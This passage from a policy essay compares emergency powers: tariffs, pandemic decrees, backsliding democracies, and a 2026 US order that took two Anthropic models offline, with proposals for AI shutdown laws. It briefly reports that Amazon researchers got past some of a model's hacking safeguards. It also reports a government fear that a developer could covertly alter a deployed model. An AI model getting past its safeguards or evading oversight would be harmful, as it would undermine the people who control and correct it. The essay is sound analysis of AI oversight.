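| 2 April | Trump declares the trade deficit an emergency and orders tariffs on nearly every country |
| 28 May | The Court of International Trade rules against the tariffs |
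| 29 August | An appeals court agrees but leaves them in place during the appeal |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs; Trump orders an end to them the same day |
| 24 March 2026 | Trump renews the emergency over the trade deficit |

The tariffs were in force for 381 days, 268 of them after a court had first found them unlawful. In the steel seizure case of 1952, 34 days passed between the first ruling against President Truman and the final one. The steel dispute was simpler, but the Supreme Court also agreed to hear it within days. In the tariff case, the appeals court took three months and the Supreme Court took nearly six more.

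Delay is especially harmful when the measure is a tax. By mid-December 2025 importers had paid more than $130 billion, and the Supreme Court did not say how they should get it back. Refunds go to the importers, so shoppers who paid higher prices may get nothing.

Congress could have acted sooner. Under the 1976 Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to deal with a resolution ending an emergency, after which members can force a vote. In March 2025 the House majority passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the February emergencies, so members could not force a vote. The Senate voted in April to end the emergency used for the Canadian tariffs. The House voted to end it only in February 2026, after its block had lapsed and nine days before the Court ruled.

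The Court ruled on what the president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether a trade deficit is one, so the emergency declaration stood. Trump also turned to a 1974 trade law that allows a general tariff of up to 15 percent for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. Under IEEPA, by contrast, the president could have kept the tariffs in place by issuing a notice each year.

*Manufactured Emergencies* argued six years earlier that judges should stop deferring to a president who lies about an emergency or grossly exaggerates one, and should check the basic facts themselves. The tariff ruling left open whether judges should do this. The ruling helps against a president who claims a power that Congress never granted, but not against one who invokes a false emergency to use a power that Congress did grant.

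### Pandemic powers

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no fixed end date. The law also set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted information that could hinder the response to Covid. In April, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) rated the risk that such measures posed to democracy around the world, using nine standards that included time limits, press freedom and a working legislature. It placed 48 countries at high risk, 34 at medium and 47 at low.

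A single severe violation was enough to put a country at high risk, and a country whose democracy was already declining moved up one risk level. The ratings therefore measured risk and don't show how many democracies failed. V-Dem's data for the rest of 2020 show no relationship between violations and reported Covid deaths. Official death counts are a poor measure, but they don't support the idea that breaking democratic standards saved lives.

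Hungary gave the power back, at least formally, in June 2020, when the government ended the emergency after about eleven weeks under the new law. But parliament created a "medical" emergency, which the government could declare without a parliamentary vote. A second Covid emergency began that November and lasted until mid-2022. The government then amended the constitution so that war in a neighbouring country could justify an emergency, and declared one over the war in Ukraine. That emergency was still in force at the start of 2026.

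Spain's constitution limits a "state of alarm" to 15 days unless the lower house of parliament extends it. The government declared one on 14 March 2020, and the house extended it six times, until 21 June. The majorities shrank as the weeks passed, and the government had to bargain with smaller parties to win the later votes. In October the government declared another and persuaded parliament to extend it for six months in a single vote. Spain's constitutional court ruled both the first lockdown and the six-month extension unconstitutional, but only after each had ended. The fortnightly votes had restrained the government while the first alarm was in force.

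New Zealand's state of national emergency lasted seven weeks, and ministers had to renew it every seven days. Parliament then passed a Covid law that continued some of the powers under new rules. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired after two years, in March 2022. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which has no sunset clause and is still in force. A deadline in a new emergency law achieves little if an older law lets the government do the same things.

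*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined earlier emergencies and found that autocracies were the more frequent offenders. It classed 115 of 853 declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency going too long.

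Countries with a stronger rule of law had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour in the pandemic. Perhaps independent courts and lawyers expose violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Governments with good reputations may also have felt safe bypassing legal requirements because most voters trusted their motives.

A state that suspends part of a human rights treaty in an emergency can formally notify the other members, a step called derogation. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that countries with declining democracies were more likely to do this, and that the notices somewhat reduced abuses. So giving formal notice can be a sign of democratic decline and still be better than suspending rights without it.

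### Five democracies in decline

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), written for the Israel Democracy Institute, compares Hungary with South Korea, India, Venezuela and Turkey. All five had been democracies for at least 15 years before they began to decline.

Turkey shows that an emergency can end without the government giving up its powers. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan governed by emergency decree for two years. Good Authority reports that his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. During the emergency, with opponents in prison and newspapers closed, voters narrowly approved a new presidential system. The emergency ended in July 2018. By then Erdoğan no longer needed it, because the new constitution let him govern by decree.

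Leaders may be able to rule by decree without formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute's study summary, *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, describes how Hugo Chávez obtained a temporary law in Venezuela in 2000 that transferred parliament's main powers to him, and issued 49 decrees. In India, Narendra Modi's government has relied on presidential orders that the institute considers an undeclared form of rule by decree. A statistical study that counts only declared emergencies would miss both cases.

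South Korea is the exception, because its parliament stopped the emergency within hours. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and troops went to the National Assembly to prevent it from meeting. Members climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. South Korea's constitution requires the president to comply when a majority of all members vote to end it. Crowds outside and hesitant soldiers helped, and Yoon complied before dawn.

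Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. They accept that many democracies have come through emergencies unharmed. The comparison is more useful for showing how the damage happens. In Turkey and Hungary, governments used emergencies to change the constitution. A ban on constitutional amendments during an emergency would have made those changes harder.

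### Which powers tend to end

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how long countries took after 850 emergencies to return to their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. Many recovered very quickly, but others took a long time or may never have recovered. Countries took longer if their constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency.

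The simplest explanation is that leaders prolong emergencies more when they gain more power from them. If so, a legislature should consider how much power it grants as well as how long the power lasts. An AI law that lets a minister suspend one named model should be easier to end than one that lets the minister direct the whole industry, since fewer officials and companies would come to depend on it.

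Peltz found that abuse was less likely in democracies with an independent high court and with opposition parties able to investigate the government. The design of the emergency rules also mattered. Vague grounds seem to be a problem, since Bjørnskov and colleagues found, in a smaller group of 97 emergencies over domestic events, that unlawful emergencies were more common where the constitution listed more conditions that justify one. Constitutions have been getting worse in this respect. The average emergency constitution listed about one type of justification in 1950 and 1.7 by 2011, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt.

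More encouragingly, they also report that the share of emergency constitutions prohibiting the government from dissolving the legislature during an emergency rose from 3.9 percent in 1979 to 15 percent by 2017. This protection matters because a dissolved legislature cannot use its power to end the emergency.

*Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, observes that constitutions pay far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end. The default when legislators do nothing seems especially important. Spain's state of alarm would have ended after 15 days, while an American national emergency continues as long as the president signs a notice every year. The United States has stricter rules for some powers. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that allows this for 30 days unless Congress extends it. He threatened to declare a national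 emergency to keep control, although Goitein notes that none of the 137 powers that a declaration makes available covers the city's police. His control lapsed in September because Congress did not extend it.

These examples favour short deadlines that only a vote can extend, but legislators may set them mostly for powers they already distrust. Countries that adopt strict rules may already have had stronger parliaments.

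### What would settle causation

Researchers cannot assign emergencies to countries at random, but they could come close by comparing countries where the legislature extended an emergency by one or two votes with countries where an extension failed by the same margin. The two groups were probably similar before the vote, so if democracy later declined more in the countries that extended the emergency, the emergency would be the likely cause. Such close votes are rare, so researchers would need to include states and provinces as well as countries.

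Researchers could also compare pairs of countries hit by disasters of similar strength, such as earthquakes. The countries in each pair would have similar incomes and democratic records, but only one would let its president declare an emergency alone. Researchers could then compare what happened to courts, elections and the press in each country over the five years after the disaster. They would have to choose the pairs before looking at the results, because they could easily find a pair to support either view.

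More precise dates would help too. V-Dem rates countries by the year, so if an emergency begins in March and the ratings fall that year, the decline may have started in January. Monthly records of arrests, newspaper closures and court rulings would show whether the decline began before the emergency.

The ratings may also partly measure the emergency itself. An expert who sees a government suspend the right to protest will probably lower the country's score, even if the right returns six months later. Researchers should therefore compare a country's score before the emergency with its score two or three years after the emergency ended. They would also need a separate end date for each power, because some powers outlast the emergency, as rule by decree did in Turkey after the emergency ended in 2018.

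## Urgent government power over AI models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an emergency order that took two AI models offline for all users. It withdrew the order on 30 June, but it is harder to tell whether the power behind it has ended, because officials have since made clear that they could issue another. The case resembles the hypothetical one in which a minister shuts down a frontier model, except that no American law clearly gave an official that power.

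### Voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

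The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. But the order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a review period managed by the government. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called it "voluntary in form".

### From release to withdrawal

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a general-use version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable and approved its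 release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

| Date (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that his researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet at the White House |
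| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
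| 1 July | Fable 5 is back worldwide |

*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) describes the calls between the first warning and the letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cyber director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles were among those who met on the Friday morning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter that evening.

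Lutnick's letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Amazon noticed the weakness within two days of the release. The government took about another day to decide, and Anthropic took under five hours to carry out the order. Lifting the order took 18 days, so if it was a mistake or had outlived its purpose, correcting it was the slowest stage.

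The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to, according to a source close to the company. The question of who should have these models predated the 11 June bypass, so officials had some time to write rules on access, or at least to agree with Anthropic on what would count as a reason to withdraw a model.

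### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials say they tried persuasion first. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official calls the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". Axios reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials with concerns.

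In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness," and several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order. On this account, a company that warns the world about dangerous AI should have paused its model as soon as the government raised a serious doubt about it.

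Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company says the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It distinguishes a narrow bypass, which gets past the safeguards in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which defeats them very broadly. Nobody had found a universal bypass, according to the company, and it doubts that any developer can prevent narrow ones. It argues that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model.

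The two sides disagree about when their talks began. An official told Axios that the talks lasted for hours early on Friday, while a person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Phone records would settle this but little else, since even on the company's timetable the government kept talking for nearly three hours after its 90-minute deadline. The continued talks fit the claim that the letter was a last resort, but not the claim that every minute counted.

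The evidence about the danger itself is harder to weigh. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and the signatories could not know what the NSA had concluded. The NSA may have seen something the others missed, or confirmed only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not deny.

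It is also unclear what had changed by the end of June. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He did not say publicly whether that meant new safeguards, a promise about future releases or a reassessment of the danger. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order removed a serious risk or the government just changed its mind.

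### A trade law used as an off switch

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

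Lutnick cited that risk but, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

Export law normally covers things that cross a border and technical information given to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable's users send it questions and receive answers, while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department had advised in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked it. The firm grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis,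 but it knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He and other lawyers also raise the question of free speech, because American courts have sometimes protected published computer code. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

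Posner and Vermeule would recognise this approach. Officials stopped the release of a model in 2026 by treating its answers as exports, much as they rescued AIG in 2008 by treating a purchase as a loan. Hamilton's warning about weak governments also applies, since officials who believed they faced an emergency had no law written for it. The law they used was poorly suited to the task because it was written to keep technology from foreigners, and it cut off Americans as well. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the government chose to readmit them first.

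### Who could review the order

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally take part in decisions on export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through that review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI, its AI testing centre, as the body responsible. White House officials had pointed to the NSA. Both may have looked at the findings, but neither has published an assessment showing that it did.

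A court could have reviewed the order, but challenging it would have been difficult. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must therefore argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had built its platform around Fable. It alleges that the government exceeded its authority under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order a week after the filing, which probably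 left the judge little to decide.

An AI company has a strong reason to sue when the government blocks its product, but it also has reasons not to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it needed officials' cooperation to get its models back and release the next ones. A lawsuit might not have brought the models back any sooner, either. In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won a first ruling 17 days after it sued. At that pace, a suit filed on Monday 15 June would have produced a ruling on 2 July, the day after Fable returned.

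Congress reviewed the order later still, and only partly. House members asked Kessler about it at a budget hearing more than two weeks after the models had come back. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Reporters found out more than the committee did. They obtained copies of the letter within days and reconstructed most of the calls, relying largely on anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who had reasons to make their own side look good.

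### Is voluntary review a licence in practice?

On 26 June OpenAI announced a restricted release of GPT-5.6. It had previewed the model to the government and, at the government's request, offered it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability within weeks. OpenAI agreed to the request without a letter from Lutnick, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline.

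The administration has not published the framework that the executive order required by 1 August, so the rules are not much clearer. In early November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Developers who take part presumably know what the government asked of them, but their customers, smaller rivals and most members of Congress do not know which models it covers or what happens when one fails.

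Critics say the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. Lawfare made this argument in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In June, a person familiar with that month's events told Axios much the same, adding that "companies will not screw with the White House". Some of the evidence comes from administration officials. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

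A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. After Kessler's answer, a developer of a very capable model has good reason to think it needs permission, and the June letter shows what the penalty might be. A licensing law would also give the developer published standards, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. The current arrangement pressures companies much as a licence would, but the public can see none of those protections.

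Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Other arguments for flexibility are stronger. A published rule must define in advance what makes a model dangerous, and that definition may be out of date within months. A detailed public explanation could show attackers where to look. Officials can aim a letter at one company's models and withdraw it as easily as they sent it. The June controls lasted 18 days, whereas an agency might need months to repeal a formal regulation. Officials also told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, so they had no reason to restrict the others.

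The public cannot check whether the government applies the same standard to every company unless the government publishes that standard. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. If so, the government either judged the two models on other grounds or treated them unequally. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the agency's policies rather than paying for more enforcement.

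Mayer Brown suggests a compromise. Export law has a holding category for technologies that officials want to control before they have worked out permanent rules. The department could use it to publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know where the threshold is. Controls in that category normally lapse after a year unless the department extends or replaces them, which would serve as a rough sunset clause. The compromise would not settle whether remote access counts as an export.

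### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Lutnick sent his letter, the administration and Anthropic had already been in court for three months. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard contract term in the same memorandum as the 30-day deployment rule.

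On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

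Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never before applied the designation to an American business.

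Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

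### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had used two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Suspends the government's measures |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Finds the measures unlawful |
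| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the right to free speech. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

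Lin's reasoning on urgency matters most for emergency government. The Constitution normally requires the government to tell a company what it is accused of and let it reply before taking away a legal right. The government may act first in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money abroad. Lin found no such urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install each new version of Claude, so it could have waited for Anthropic's reply without risking that the company would slip in a harmful version. A reply would also have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's access.

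The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to trust the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defence work.

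The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. But the judges disagreed about how closely to examine the government's reasons. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model and found none. Katsas accepted the department's fear as reasonable and left it to the secretary to weigh the competing interests. British judges disagreed in a similar way in *Liversidge v Anderson*.

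Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

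None of this proves that the June order was another punishment. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm, and the government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. Ackerman worries less about emergency powers when officials have no reason to treat the people affected as enemies, but the president had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" less than four months before the order. Even a justified order would have looked suspicious after that, which is a practical reason to have someone outside the administration confirm the evidence.

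A June lawsuit would also have tested Lin's rule on a harder case. The government could not point to a specific danger in February, but in June it had a finding from Amazon and a model already in public use, so a judge might well have accepted that it could act first. The government would still have had to explain why it could not give Anthropic the details during an afternoon of phone calls.

### California's proposal

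*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published in November 2026, recommends that California's legislature create a state shutdown power. The law would set a trigger for a shutdown order, which would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it. The report does not name the official who would decide. It also recommends standby authority to cap automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The legislature would grant this authority in advance, and officials would leave it unused until they needed it. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

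A trigger written into law would improve on the June letter, but how much would depend on its wording. California already defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. In June the two sides agreed that a very capable hacking model could do great harm. They disagreed about whether this weakness made harm much more likely, and a casualty threshold would not have settled that. A trigger that independent testers could check would reduce such disputes. For example, the law could allow an order only if a model completes a standard set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards switched on.

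Letting a shutdown order take effect before a court reviews it makes sense when the expected harm of waiting is greater than the cost of the shutdown. Suppose switching off a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. Acting before the review is worthwhile if a real danger would cause more than $200 million of damage a day, since a tenth of that is $20 million. A longer review does not change this comparison, because both costs grow with each day, but it does make a false alarm more expensive. If the danger turned out not to exist, a shutdown during a 17-day review, the time the first Pentagon ruling took, would cost $340 million, compared with $60 million for a three-day review. If California lets orders take effect at once, it should also give the court a short deadline.

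The choice of official matters. The governor would be the easiest for voters to hold to account, but might want to look decisive before an election. The state's Office of Emergency Services already receives developers' reports of safety incidents, so it would probably know of a danger first. One of Rossiter's conditions is that the people who use an emergency power should not decide when it starts. California could meet this condition by letting the Office of Emergency Services request an order and requiring a second official, such as the attorney general, to sign it.

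A cap on automated research would be harder to end than the shutdown of one model. A shutdown can end once testers confirm that the developer has repaired the model, but a cap responds to the fear that AI will improve faster than people can supervise it, which may last for years. A California cap would also cover only work the state can regulate, so developers might move the research to Texas or abroad. Legislators could make the cap easier to end by adding a sunset clause, but only other governments could do much about research that moves out of the state.

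### The AI Kill Switch Act

In Congress, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three weeks after Fable returned. The bill would require developers to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order some shutdowns.

The off-switch requirement would have changed nothing in June, when Anthropic switched off both models in less than five hours. The emergency power matters more, because it would replace a strained reading of export law with a power that Congress had approved. In June the commerce secretary signed the letter after the treasury secretary had led much of the persuasion and the NSA had reviewed the evidence, so it is hard to say who should answer for the result, a small example of the problem of many hands. The new power would make one department responsible, so Frazier's complaint that it is unclear who would use a kill switch applies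 less to this bill than to California's plan.

The bill could still leave the Commerce Department free to send another letter. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case, an administration that ignored a procedure set by Congress would have a weak legal case, but a court would need time to rule. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by making the new procedure the only lawful way to order a domestic shutdown. It could also require written reasons within a day and end each order after 14 days unless a court or Congress extended it. With that limit, the June order would have expired on the 26th, the day the government let the first organisations use Mythos 5 again.

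### The five questions

| Question | The June order | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The commerce secretary, after calls involving the White House and the Treasury | An official not yet named |
| On what evidence? | Amazon's findings and a government assessment that nobody has published | Evidence that meets a trigger set in law |
| For how long? | No announced end date; 18 days in practice | At least until a court has reviewed the order, unless officials withdraw it first |
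| Who can end it? | The commerce secretary; Congress or a court in principle | A court, and presumably the official who issued it |
| Who can later find out what was done? | Reporters and members of Congress, in part | The reviewing court; the public only if the court publishes its reasons |

California's proposal does better on evidence and on who can end an order, mainly because a court is expected to review each order. The June order does better only on the first question, since it is publicly known that Lutnick signed it. Neither sets a fixed time limit, as Canada's Emergencies Act does, or guarantees that a legislature would see the evidence while the order was still in force.
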